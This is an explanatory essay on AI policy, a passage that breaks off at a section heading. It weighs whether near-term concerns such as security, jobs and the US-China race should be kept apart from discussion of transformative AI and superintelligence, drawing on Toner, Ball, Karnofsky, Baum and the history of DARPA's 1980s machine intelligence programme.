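# Near-Term AI Policy and Transformative AI: Whether to Keep the Two Conversations Apart

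## Two conversations about AI and the terms they use

AI policy is the laws, budgets and diplomatic choices governments use to respond to artificial intelligence. People who discuss it are usually having one of two conversations. One is about how current systems, and those likely to appear within a few years, affect national security, jobs and growth. The other is about AI that could change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Speakers often switch between the two without saying so, sometimes within a sentence.

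On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called for a slowdown so that safety measures could catch up. The next day a reporter in Ireland asked US President Donald Trump whether the AI industry should slow down or accept regulation. Trump replied that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", as Superville and Tang reported in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026).

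Winning the AI race could mean using AI widely and well. The winner would be the country whose factories, hospitals and armed forces adopted current tools soonest, and the benefits would come slowly, as higher productivity. Winning could also mean building the first machine that far exceeds human intelligence, in which case a lead of a few months might decide the winner permanently. A government that wanted wide use would spend on training, power supply and procurement, and could accept a rival having a slightly better model. If it expected superintelligence, it would care mostly about who builds it first and whether anyone can control it.

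Other American politicians have been just as hard to place in either conversation. Elgan (2026), in *Let's compete with China on AI social impact*, quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who said that if China pulled ahead on AI "then nothing else matters". Bessent seems to have had something more powerful than office software in mind. Senator Chris Coons, whom Elgan also quoted, spoke of Chinese weapons, cyberattacks on American industry and economic security, all of which present systems already affect. The image of a race covers both men's fears. According to Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025), its promoters count research breakthroughs, control of technical standards and the arrival of superintelligence as parts of one contest. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, counted at least five separate races between the United States and China,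 including those to bring AI into the economy and into national security organisations.

### Near-term concerns

Near-term concerns are the policy questions that AI systems raise now or will probably raise within a few years. In national security, examples include hacking, surveillance and autonomous weapons. AI can help attackers find weaknesses in software and help defenders close them. In Wiblin and Harris's interview *Helen Toner on the new 30-person research group in DC* (2019), Toner, a specialist in AI and security policy, gives the example of Xinjiang, where the Chinese government has used AI as one part of a larger system for watching and detaining Muslims. Weapons that act without direct human control raise legal and ethical questions that armed forces have to answer before they deploy the weapons.

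One economic worry is that machines will take over tasks and reduce demand for the people who do them. In *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the White House's National Science and Technology Council expected lower-wage jobs to be hit hardest and saw a risk that automation would widen the pay gap between more and less educated workers. A newer concern is the data centres that run AI. Superville and Tang found Americans of both parties complaining that the centres take up farmland, use water and raise electricity bills.

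Much of the near-term conversation compares AI with electricity, which economists class as a general-purpose technology. Such a technology starts with much room for improvement and eventually has many uses, many users and many side effects on other fields. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) takes this definition from the economist Richard Lipsey and colleagues and gives the steam engine and the computer as other examples. Productivity gains often come late, after people have made the other inventions that the technology needs.

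Diffusion is the spread of a technology into use, as distinct from its invention. Toner pointed out in 2019 that nobody could electrify an office by buying one electrical device, because the wiring had to come first. For the same reason, she found it odd to ask who would "get" AI first, and thought it more useful to ask who would use it widely, and how. Such delays may be one reason people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run, a pattern known as Amara's law.

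Whether the United States or China is ahead in AI depends on whether one measures invention or diffusion. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, the American companies Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $650 billion in 2026. Alibaba, one of the largest Chinese firms in the field, plans to spend about $53 billion over three years. The American lead would be decisive if only computing power mattered, but Chinese policymakers have put more weight on efficient models and adoption. China does not necessarily lead in adoption, however. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* cites a July 2024 survey in which 83 percent of Chinese organisations reported using generative AI, compared with 65 percent of American ones, but warns that different surveys give contradictory comparisons.

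### Transformative AI

The second conversation has its own vocabulary, much of which comes from people who give money away. Holden Karnofsky was at the time a leading figure at Open Philanthropy, a foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, and needed a term for the kind of AI that would matter most to a funder. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI, roughly, as AI that brings about "a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". Since this leaves a great deal to judgement, Karnofsky added a more detailed definition, which a system or technology could meet in any of three ways:

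- AI systems could do, without human help, everything that human scientists do in developing another technology, where that technology goes on to be the main driver of such a transition.
- AI systems could perform, unaided and at a cost similar to human pay, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages.
- A technology that is itself built around AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could become advanced enough to be the main driver of the transition.

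Neither definition strictly implies the other. Both leave aside whether a machine is conscious or thinks as people do, and a system could qualify while lacking many human abilities. Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years (by 2036) at 10 percent or more, but held that nobody could forecast the date with confidence. Open Philanthropy later conceded that this estimate was very contentious. It also stressed that by "transformative AI" it meant something far larger than people usually mean by "transformative technologies" or a "4th industrial revolution".

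That warning was needed because consultants, think tanks and the White House were all using "transform" for much smaller changes. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone tried to clarify the idea by dividing it into three levels. All three require what they call practically irreversible change, which no motivated group could undo with the will, knowledge and resources available to it. The levels differ in how extreme the change is and how many parts of life it reaches.

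| Level | What changes | Historical technology | AI that might do it, according to Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | Mainly one domain, such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons | Widespread surveillance; drone swarms |
| Transformative | Most important aspects of life and society | Electricity; the internal combustion engine | Software that people operate in ordinary language; automated decision-making |
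| Radically transformative | The same, and so extremely that measures of human progress and well-being change radically | No single technology; the agricultural and industrial revolutions | Systems that together can do most economically relevant tasks |

No single invention exemplifies the radically transformative level, because historians do not agree that any one machine, even the steam engine, caused the industrial revolution. Clusters of technologies, together with other changes in society, seem to have caused it. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone add that AI may be such a cluster, since one underlying method produces language software, computer vision and robots.

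The scale's middle level, called simply "transformative", covers changes comparable to electricity. Karnofsky used "transformative AI" for something bigger, which corresponds to the scale's "radically transformative" level. That level also includes changes larger than the industrial revolution. Two people can therefore agree that AI will be transformative while one expects a change comparable to electricity and the other expects a break in human history. From here on, "transformative AI" without qualification has Karnofsky's meaning.

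### AGI and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, broadly, a system that matches people across most intellectual tasks, but definitions vary. The National Science and Technology Council required behaviour at least as advanced as a person's across the full range of cognitive tasks. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) requires human-level performance across most of them. Kahl and Mitre describe a hypothetical AI that could outthink the smartest humans. A system could meet the Brookings standard well before it met Kahl and Mitre's, so two forecasters who agree about the technology may give different dates for AGI.

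Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. Karnofsky quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of it as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains".

Both terms describe what a machine can do, whereas "transformative" describes what happens to society. A system could therefore be transformative without being AGI. Karnofsky's example is a system that reads the scientific literature, forms hypotheses and designs experiments, and so speeds up technological progress as much as the industrial revolution did, but is poor at much else. Karnofsky thought that AGI would very likely be transformative, but did not treat this as true by definition.

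### Two communities, 2014 to 2019

Hopes and fears about human-level machines are as old as AI research, but for decades most researchers avoided the subject, partly because early predictions had failed and talk of thinking machines threatened their respectability. *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018) traces the modern quarrel to two developments. First, deep learning, which trains many-layered networks on large amounts of data, began to produce useful products. This drew attention to present AI and made bolder forecasts more believable. Then in 2014 Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a sober philosophical book about machines that might escape human control, and several celebrities repeated its warning.

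Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, responded in the *New York Times* in 2016 that such "hand-wringing" about future AI distracted people from discrimination that machine-learning systems were already causing in workplaces and courts. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worry about future AI to worry about overpopulation on Mars. Another researcher, Oren Etzioni, suggested that AI more than 25 years away did not deserve attention. The computer scientist Stuart Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied that it could deserve attention.

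Baum called the two camps "presentists" and "futurists". According to Baum, many futurists started with the ethical principle that future lives count as much as present ones and came to AI because it might affect so many of them, whereas presentists started with existing systems and asked how they affected people. Baum admitted that this division was a generalisation and that some experts belonged to both camps. The terms "near-term" and "long-term" are also imprecise, because they conflate at least four distinctions.

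In 2016 the US government cautiously sided with those who wanted policy to focus on near-term AI. It held five public workshops on AI that year, and according to one observer, many speakers urged attention to short-term concerns rather than AGI. That October the National Science and Technology Council published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, in which its Committee on Technology concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent general AI "should have little impact on current policy".

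The committee agreed with most private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away. Whatever the timeline, it argued, the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies in the near to medium term whether or not fears of harmful superintelligence were justified. It held that the best way to prepare for speculative risks was to address the security, privacy and safety problems already visible, and to fund research on more advanced systems. The committee thought it prudent to pay "some attention" to harmful superintelligence, but not to make it the main driver of policy.

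This reasoning works for measures that people in both conversations favour, such as better computer security. It doesn't help where they disagree, as they do on whether to slow AI development, which the reporter asked Trump about. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the long-term safety of AI, quoted the passage at length in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016). In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, Hibbard (2016) objected to a different passage, in which the Council noted that many people had compared the promise of AI to that of mobile computing. Hibbard thought a better comparison was the first appearance of life on Earth and the evolution of the human brain.

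Over the next few years, the near-term conversation in Washington turned towards China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts how Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told the Senate in 2018 that limits on American work in areas such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead.

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy granted Georgetown University $55 million over five years for a new think tank, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Georgetown announced it on 28 February (Muehlhauser 2019, *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank*). Jason Matheny, who had run the research agency of the US intelligence services, was the centre's first director. Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, became director of strategy. The grant was Open Philanthropy's largest up to that time, and later rounds took CSET's total funding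 above $100 million.

The money came from the long-term side, from Open Philanthropy, which filed the grant under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI" and gave its reasons in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. It expected demands for government action to grow as AI improved, and thought the outcome could depend heavily on how well advisers informed the people in charge. It also believed national security officials were often too concerned with technological superiority. Superiority does not prevent accidents, and the foundation feared that pursuing it single-mindedly could feed an arms race. Open Philanthropy also worried that the grant might come too early to produce useful advice, and that the centre might prompt premature and harmful regulation by drawing attention to AI.

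CSET's daily work, however, was near-term. Its staff first focused on AI and national security, especially competition between the United States and China, and answered officials' questions on topics such as export controls and immigration. A foundation worried about transformative AI was now paying for advice on current AI, and CSET's staff had to decide how much that advice should address transformative AI.

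There are four main positions on whether to keep the two conversations apart. Toner argued in 2019 for keeping them apart, because mixing them leads people to overrate present AI and underrate what may come later. Critics of the division, including Baum, hold that near-term and long-term concerns overlap enough for people to work on them together. A third position is that governments should make policy only about present AI. The fourth is that governments should build today's policy around transformative AI and judge present measures by how well they prepare for it.

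## The case for keeping the two conversations apart

Nobody seems to have set out the whole argument for separation in one place. Toner supplied several pieces of it in 2019 and the policy analyst Dean Ball supplied others in 2025. Critics of AI hype have added more, often without wanting separation themselves. Put together, the argument has four steps:

1. The two conversations have different subjects, rest on different evidence, concern different decision-makers and cover different periods.
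2. People who mix them treat present systems as though as much depended on them as on transformative AI, and so overrate the present.
3. People who mix them also assume that future systems will share the defects of present ones, and so underrate the future.
4. Both mistakes send money, law and attention to the wrong places.

Toner and Ball are unusual in worrying both that people overrate present AI and that they underrate future AI. Many people share only one of these worries. For example, someone who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy can agree that talk of it leads people to overrate present AI, but is unlikely to agree that anyone underrates future AI.

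### Two subjects under one name

Ball spent five months in the White House as the main staff writer of the American AI Action Plan, according to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. In Hyperdimensional's *How I Approach AI Policy*, written in late 2025, Ball starts by complaining that people mean radically different things by "artificial intelligence". Some expect systems that can do all human mental work unaided. Others think such systems are impossible, or decline to discuss them, but may still be enthusiastic about what Ball calls "really good LLMs", better versions of the large language models behind today's chatbots.

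Ball guessed that the models of 2025 lacked two abilities that transformative AI would have: pursuing a goal sensibly over long periods, and learning from experience as a person does in a new job. He guessed that someone would first build systems with both abilities between 2029 and 2035, but he was very unsure of the dates. He thought existing laws and institutions could adapt to current models with some effort, but that transformative AI might require people to rethink nearly all of them.

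The two conversations also differ in their evidence and in who can act on it. Researchers can test a current model, but claims about transformative AI rest on forecasts, and Ball wants much more confidence in a forecast before he recommends a costly law because of it. In its first six months, Toner's centre, CSET, prepared recommendations on visa rules and asked the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops American technical standards, to set up a national test bed for AI products. Agencies with the power to act on these proposals already existed. For transformative AI, Ball could only suggest that people start imagining the institutions it might need.

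Some good evidence that the distinction is useful comes from Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint essay by two groups of forecasters who disagree about the future. The *AI 2027* group expects AI to transform the world radically within about a decade, while the *AI as Normal Technology* group expects gradual change like that from electricity or the internet. They agreed to define "strong AGI" as systems that can do virtually everything people can, as well as the best people but faster and more cheaply. Both groups accepted that AI will be a normal technology before strong AGI exists, and that if companies built and deployed strong AGI within the next decade, the result would not be normal at all.

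The essay grew out of a workshop that CSET hosted in July 2025, where participants from both sides spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near term and found none. Much of their public quarrel had apparently arisen because they were discussing different periods. But the boundary between those periods is blurred. In a footnote, the *AI 2027* side says that AI might stop being a normal technology somewhat before the first strong AGI.

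### Electricity, nuclear weapons and advanced statistics

Shortly before her 2019 interview with Wiblin and Harris, Toner testified to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress set up to examine the risks of dealing with China. Her main message was that AI is a very broad set of methods. She thought officials often treated it like a particular rocket or aircraft, a "widget" that they could lock safely inside the country.

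Wiblin asked about another popular comparison, between AI and nuclear weapons. Toner thought it was a poor one because one can ask whether a country has nuclear weapons, how many it has and of which types, but nobody can count its AI that way. Even autonomous weapons are hard to count, since people disagree about whether a land mine or an automatic missile defence system is one. She found it more useful to think of AI as something that gradually improves software.

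Toner thought electricity was a better comparison, though an imperfect one. It made some new weapons possible, but it affected armies far more by changing their communications, transport and supply. She expected AI to do the same. She thought that people looking back in 50 or 100 years would care more about how the Pentagon had organised its data than about robots with guns, and she expected the first military uses to be in personnel, finance and logistics. Wiblin objected that software can be copied, so a good algorithm might reach millions of users far sooner than electric wiring did, and Toner agreed.

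Toner also suggested testing claims about AI by replacing "AI" with "advanced statistics" and seeing whether the sentence still makes sense, a test she thought came from Ryan Calo of the University of Washington. "The army needs more people who understand AI" passes. "We must stop other countries from getting AI" does not, and Wiblin joked about keeping other countries from getting the t-test, a method taught in every introductory statistics course. The test is good for spotting sentences that sound sensible only because the listener is picturing a single powerful machine.

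It works less well for particular applications. Wiblin recalled that statisticians in the Second World War estimated German tank production from the serial numbers on captured or destroyed tanks, and that this method was worth keeping secret. Toner replied that the method was more like a single trained model, or a dataset for a critical system, than like machine learning as a whole. She accepted that states could keep some software to themselves, and gave hacking tools as the best example.

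When Wiblin asked whether people in Washington worried too much or too little about AI, Toner said that they varied hugely but that hype was probably "a little bit higher" than it should be. She then cited Amara's law, but warned that she was overgeneralising. She did not say that talk of superintelligence had caused the hype, so her interview is better evidence that officials overrated present AI than of why they did.

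A later critique, the AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology*, blames AI companies for skewing debates about AI's current effects on society by repeatedly announcing that AGI is close. Tech Policy Press' *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* advises policymakers to be especially suspicious when industry backs a proposal that treats AGI as necessarily good for the public. Coyne (2026), in *Cutting Through the AI Hype*, describes daily headlines about AI "reshaping society" alongside even grander ones about AGI ending work or curing cancer. These critics show that claims about current AI and claims about AGI circulate together and that companies benefit from the confusion, but they don't measure how much a belief in AGI raises anyone's opinion of current products.

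The confusion is easy to find in talk of a race with China. Elsa Kania, a colleague of Toner's at CSET, said in the Future of Life Institute's *Beyond the Arms Race Narrative* that people constantly asked her who was winning. She would ask whether they meant the race to AGI or the race to use AI well.

### How locking up AI could lose the lead

Toner's fullest example of a bad policy begins with officials who think of AI as a device that the United States has and China wants, so they try to keep it in the country. They could restrict immigration by researchers, either from everywhere or only from rival countries, or put the technology under export control. Toner told Wiblin and Harris that export control also restricts people, because the rules count a foreigner starting work on controlled technology in an American laboratory as a "deemed export."

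Toner thought such rules made sense provided that the government could contain the technology and researchers agreed that it should. Rockets meet both conditions. A rocket is more or less a missile, and it is easy to persuade the people who build American rockets that North Korea should not have them.

AI in 2019 met neither condition. Researchers published almost all their results online, and many used TensorFlow and PyTorch, free software from companies. They also cared about this openness. When OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 that year because people might misuse it, other researchers were "pretty outraged", even though OpenAI had explained that it was acting for the public benefit. Toner expected them to react even worse to similar government restrictions.

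Controls intended to protect the American lead could drive away the researchers who produced it. Toner thought Americans who disliked the rules would probably look to Canada or Britain, while some researchers who had come from China or Russia might go home. Their departure would damage the country's greatest advantage, its ability to attract talent. She cited a chart of where inventors, meaning people who hold patents, move. From it she estimated that the United States had a net gain of about 190,000 people and China a net loss of about 50,000. She guessed that a chart of AI researchers would look similar. Two of her friends, who studied machine learning at Tsinghua University in Beijing, had taken it for granted that the best internships were with American companies.

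Toner's reasoning is convincing for AI research as it was in 2019. It is weaker where AI depends on something a government can stop at the border, such as the advanced chips whose export the United States later restricted. It also applies less to a single valuable model than to the whole field, as Toner's own distinction implies.

Toner traced the mistake to habits that officials had formed with rockets and aircraft, so the example doesn't show that anyone had confused present AI with future AI. But a belief in transformative AI could lead to the same policy, because someone who expects one decisive machine has good reason to want access to it restricted. It would be a mistake to apply that conclusion to all of machine learning, which, as Wiblin remarked at the time, companies used mostly to recommend videos and music.

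### Judging future systems by present ones

The opposite mistake is to assume that AI will never do well what it does badly now. Toner avoided this in the same interview. She told Wiblin and Harris that the machine learning systems of 2019 were brittle, easy to fool and far from ready for a battlefield, where an enemy would be trying to deceive them. Yet she expected machine learning to become important in hacking, because a system could practise against a simulated network and learn quickly from the results. She did not believe that hackers were using it widely yet, and as far as she knew, the entrants in a 2016 automated hacking contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had not used it either. AI-assisted hacking has since become a standard near-term concern.

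Ball expects people to make the mistake on a larger scale. In Hyperdimensional, he predicts that once transformative systems exist, even the greatest enthusiasts will decide that the language models of 2025 were barely thinking, if at all. If he is right, the failures of a 2025 chatbot are poor evidence of what transformative AI could do. Ball also complains that in much of polite society, anyone who discussed future systems seriously risked becoming an outcast, which would make it easy to underrate those systems whatever the evidence.

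The "advanced statistics" test can encourage this mistake. "Advanced statistics might escape human control" sounds ridiculous only because the phrase calls to mind methods that people already understand, which are no guide to what later systems could do. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang thought a similar phrase, "applied statistics", would have been a better name for AI from the start. The historian Thomas Haigh objects to that phrase on other grounds in *Between the Booms*, published in Communications of the ACM. He agrees that most current AI works by modelling statistical patterns in large collections of data, but the methods that dominated the field from the 1960s to the 1980s owed nothing to statistics. The label may not fit the AI of 2040 either.

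Toner used the test only for current AI. Wiblin asked her about machines that learn general principles of reasoning and can act in unfamiliar situations as people do. She replied that she did not consider this in her "day job", though it was interesting to read about at weekends. She said Washington had a "healthy skepticism" about the idea, and that CSET existed to help with decisions officials would soon have to make. Toner did not deny that such machines were possible, but she kept the possibility out of her advice on visas, which is roughly what separation requires of an adviser.

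### The Pentagon's machine intelligence programme

Overrating AI now can cause people to underrate it later. *The Perils of Overhyping Artificial Intelligence* (Ciocca, Horowitz and Kahn, 2021) illustrates this with a ten-year, $1 billion machine intelligence programme that DARPA began in 1983. Computer scientists called it unrealistic from the start. The Pentagon thought it failed badly, and a long "AI winter" followed, in which the armed forces and other funders avoided large investments in AI and abandoned promising research.

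*A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI* (Salisbury, 2020) tells the story in more detail. Japan had announced a large AI programme in 1982, and many Americans already feared that Japan would overtake them in technology. DARPA's planners drew their Strategic Computing Program as a pyramid, with microelectronics at the bottom and machine intelligence at the top. But Congress would pay only for concrete objectives and milestones. Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, wanted to develop the underlying technology broadly and let applications follow. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, wanted to start from military applications. The final plan of October 1983 largely followed Cooper's approach, tying the AI research to a driverless land vehicle, an assistant for pilots and a system for managing battles.

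DARPA's plan combined near-term and long-term aims in a single budget. DARPA promised Congress useful military products and, on the same ten-year schedule, an advance towards general machine intelligence that nobody knew how to make. The parts depended on one another, so one late breakthrough could delay the rest. In 1984, the computer scientist Severo Ornstein and several co-authors wrote that the plan showed "unwarranted optimism" and the usual exaggeration of scientific proposals.

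Saul Amarel took over DARPA's computing office in 1985 and soon decided that general AI had been too ambitious a goal. Systems that worked in one setting did not work in others. A vision system that could steer a vehicle, for example, could not be adapted to a factory. Congress cut DARPA's budget by $47.5 million in 1985, and a law to balance the federal budget then forced further cuts across the government. Later planners removed machine intelligence's separate block from the programme's pyramid and filed it under software. DARPA stopped mentioning the programme to Congress after 1988, and by 1990 its original AI goals had disappeared. Meanwhile, the programme's work on speech recognition and language had reached military and commercial users.

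The Pentagon was again investing heavily in AI, and Ciocca and colleagues feared that if it expected too much and could not tolerate failures, it might once more give up on the technology and let rivals get ahead. People who care mainly about transformative AI therefore have their own reason to object to exaggerated claims about what present AI can do.

The history supports this account only in part. Salisbury blames the programme's end on budget cuts as well as on its lack of progress, and the cuts did not reflect a judgement about AI. The winter also had commercial causes. According to Haigh in Communications of the ACM, businesses had rushed to buy "expert systems", programs that applied rules taken from human specialists, and investors pulled out when sales slumped. Attendance at AI conferences fell sharply after 1986 and did not fully recover until the early 2010s. Grants became harder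 to get, which hurt graduate students in particular. But Haigh found no evidence that universities dropped their AI courses or that established professors left the field in large numbers. He thinks AI became more interesting, because researchers had lost faith in the old approaches and had room to try others. Neural networks, on which most current AI depends, were one of the approaches that revived in those years. The disappointment clearly cost researchers money, but it is harder to say whether it delayed the discoveries that eventually mattered.

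Passing a law too early may do more lasting damage than making a grant too early. Ball opposed SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of frontier models, partly because it would have put into law a threshold based on the computing power used to train a model. He writes in Hyperdimensional that the threshold was out of date before Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. Ball argues more generally that early rules shape later ones, so lawmakers who legislate for a technology they have not seen may find it hard to undo their guesses.

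AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously, but in *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) it says it thinks AGI and superintelligence get too much attention at a time when existing models urgently need governing. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) saw this happening in Britain, where the government was planning to focus an international AI summit on "safety", a word that people often connect with superintelligence, rather than on privacy, work or human rights.

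### A seat for the long-term question

The most serious objection to separation is that it may leave transformative AI with no place in government. Officials spend their days on near-term questions, and if they rule out transformative AI whenever those come up, the people with power may never discuss it. CSET is an awkward example for defenders of separation because its director of strategy did not consider generally reasoning machines part of her job, even though a funder was worried about transformative AI.

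The structure of the White House adds to the difficulty. In *Tantum Collins on what he's learned as an AI policy insider* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), Collins, a former member of its Office of Science and Technology Policy, said that no clear body coordinated the government's work on AI. He said the science office did more of the long-range thinking, while the National Security Council was closer to senior leaders' decisions but spent more of its time reacting to events. Transformative AI might therefore get plenty of thought in the science office and none in the National Security Council, where that thought would have more influence.

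Ball does not expect politicians to correct this by themselves. According to a summary of his interview with Wiblin, he predicts that near-term political and economic incentives will drive AI governance more than long-term risk will. A reader of his essay in Hyperdimensional pointed out that Ball wants to wait for better evidence before passing costly laws, but also predicts that the politics of AI will become cruder and more populist. By the time the evidence is good enough, the reader argued, it may be impossible to pass a sensible law.

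One option is to separate the arguments while the people continue to work together. In 80,000 Hours' *Inside the Biden admin's AI Policy approach*, Jake Sullivan, the US National Security Advisor from 2021 to 2025, explains how he sorted AI's risks and opportunities into four categories: security, economic, social and existential. A single official can work on all four, as long as they don't use an existential fear to settle a question about, say, jobs.

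Governments already work on some extreme risks under other names. Collins told Wiblin and Harris that national security staff had worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons long before AI was involved in either, and that AI was now a leading concern for almost all of them. They can work on these dangers without accepting any forecast of superintelligence. This helps more with the harm people might do using AI than with the risk of AI itself escaping control, since no existing office has spent decades on the latter.

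The long-term question also has more forums of its own than it did in 2019. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) wrote *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* for RAND, a research organisation that has advised the US government on security since the early Cold War. The paper is for policymakers and strategists preparing for transformative AI.

In the meantime, governments can take measures that make sense whichever forecast is right. Ball calls this a "no regrets" approach and proposes designing institutions for transformative AI in parallel. Both groups behind the joint essay in Asterisk support such measures, including independent audits of AI developers, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They also want governments to watch for any company whose AI is improving very rapidly in secret, a concern about transformative AI that even the sceptical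 group thought deserved attention now.

The best reply, I think, lies in how Ball changed his mind about regulation.

Ball suspected in 2024 that AI models would soon create new biological and cyber risks, but he did not support SB 1047 because he was not confident enough about when or how those risks would emerge. He said publicly that he would reconsider if models learned to reflect on their reasoning, catch mistakes and backtrack. OpenAI then released o1, its first reasoning model, and after a few weeks of experiments Ball decided that it met his condition. A year later, as he recounts in Hyperdimensional, he supported SB 53, the successor to the bill he had opposed. Officials could also name in advance the evidence that would turn a forecast into a matter for present policy, and assign someone to look for it.

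This works only if progress is slow enough for governments to respond. In *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET*, a 2025 ChinaTalk interview, Toner said that if automated researchers made ten years of progress in six months, the government would have no time to form a commission, wait for its report and debate it in the next legislative session. She did not think this was the most likely outcome. She thought AI might well remain "jagged", or very good at some tasks and surprisingly bad at others, which would slow it down and give governments time to adapt.

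Toner was by then CSET's interim executive director, and her view of its work had changed. She said the "giant gulf" between systems that researchers could test and hypothetical worries about AGI had shrunk in two years. Researchers could now study current systems and extrapolate to later ones, which suited CSET's methods. Most of her staff were still not "AGI-pilled", and she did not plan to publish a prediction of when AGI would arrive, but CSET was hiring someone to work on frontier AI.

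## The case against dividing near-term from long-term concerns

By 2025 Toner thought that researchers could learn about later AI systems by studying current ones. Some academics had argued for years that the line between near-term and long-term AI was in the wrong place, or that nobody should have drawn it. They say that the two labels describe problems badly, and that people in both camps want many of the same policies but waste effort quarrelling. A person could accept either claim without the other, since bad labels can hide conflicts as well as agreement.

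### Four dimensions

In 2020, Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone found that people were using "near-term" and "long-term" for four different distinctions. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) later built on their analysis. Each distinction is a matter of degree, but the table shows only the two ends.

| Dimension | Question | "Near-term" end | "Long-term" end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How advanced is the AI? | Systems that exist now | Far more advanced systems |
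| Impacts | When does society feel the effects? | Immediately | Over many years or generations |
| Certainty | How well do people understand the problem? | Well enough to measure it | Only through speculation |
| Extremity | How large could the effects be? | Limited | Enough to alter humanity's future |

The labels "near-term" and "long-term" work well for the examples people usually choose. Racially biased software for rating prisoners who seek parole exists now, harms people immediately, has left plenty of evidence and does not threaten humanity. A superintelligence that escapes human control is the opposite in all four respects.

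Other problems are harder to classify as near-term or long-term. Suppose a dictatorship uses AI to watch its citizens and becomes much harder to overthrow. In Wiblin and Harris's 2023 interview with Collins, Wiblin imagined software that reads every message people send and listens through the microphones in almost every room. In terms of the capabilities required, this is mostly a near-term problem. China was already using AI to watch people in Xinjiang in 2019, though watching a whole country that closely would probably take better systems. In terms of impacts, it is both, because the police can arrest people today, but the regime could last for generations if nobody can organise against it.

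Certainty varies as well. Researchers can document the surveillance, but nobody knows whether it can keep a government in power permanently. The harm also varies in extremity, from a single arrest to what Stix and Maas call value lock-in, in which the people alive at one time impose their values on civilisation indefinitely. That could destroy humanity's prospects, so it would count as an existential risk even if nobody died.

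An official who treated this problem as near-term might count the arrests and overlook the chance that the regime becomes permanent, while one who treated it as long-term might wait for technology that the police already have. Under Karnofsky's definition, advanced surveillance technology can count as transformative AI.

Prunkl and Whittlestone also thought the labels hid why people disagree. One person might work on bias in present systems because they believe society should help the worst off first. Another might do so because they expect AI to improve slowly, or doubt that anyone can usefully prepare for machines that do not exist. Rapid progress in AI should lead someone who expected slow progress to reconsider their priorities, but it has no bearing on a moral belief about the worst off. Prunkl and Whittlestone therefore asked researchers to specify which systems and effects they meant,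 and to state the assumptions behind their priorities.

Others would add a middle category. The University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* starts from the Collingridge dilemma, which is that people cannot predict a technology's effects while it is new, and by the time they can see the effects, it is often too late to change them. It proposes studying what current research might lead to in 5 to 15 years, when the effects are partly predictable and there is still time to influence them. But Ball's guess for transformative AI, 2029 to 2035, was only four to ten years away when he made it. If he is right, transformative AI is itself a medium-term problem, and the two conversations no longer cover clearly different periods. They would still differ in their subjects and evidence, so this is a stronger objection to the phrase "long-term"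 than to keeping the conversations separate.

### Present harms with long consequences

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) argue in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* that the division is a mistake because each camp has something the other needs. People who worry about long-term outcomes should pay attention to today's research directions, policies and collaborations, which could affect those outcomes. People who worry about the present could use the other camp's forecasts and contingency plans.

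Stix and Maas suggest that present problems could have long-term effects by making a society more turbulent, and so more vulnerable to the dangers of advanced AI, and because early ways of thinking about AI could prove hard to change. They also expect surveillance, job automation and military uses to become more disruptive as AI improves.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) proposes that smaller harms, of the kind people usually call ethical or social risks, could accumulate until they pass a critical threshold and cause an existential catastrophe. Most discussion of AI instead follows the philosopher Toby Ord, who describes an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event. If harms can accumulate in this way, a present harm can't be dismissed as irrelevant to existential risk just because it is small.

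None of this shows how strong the links between near-term and long-term concerns are. Even Baum, who wants the two camps to cooperate, concedes that present cases of racial bias may have little long-term effect compared with transformative AI. Anyone who claims that fixing a biased hiring tool also reduces the risk of catastrophe still has to explain how it does so.

### Baum's new factions

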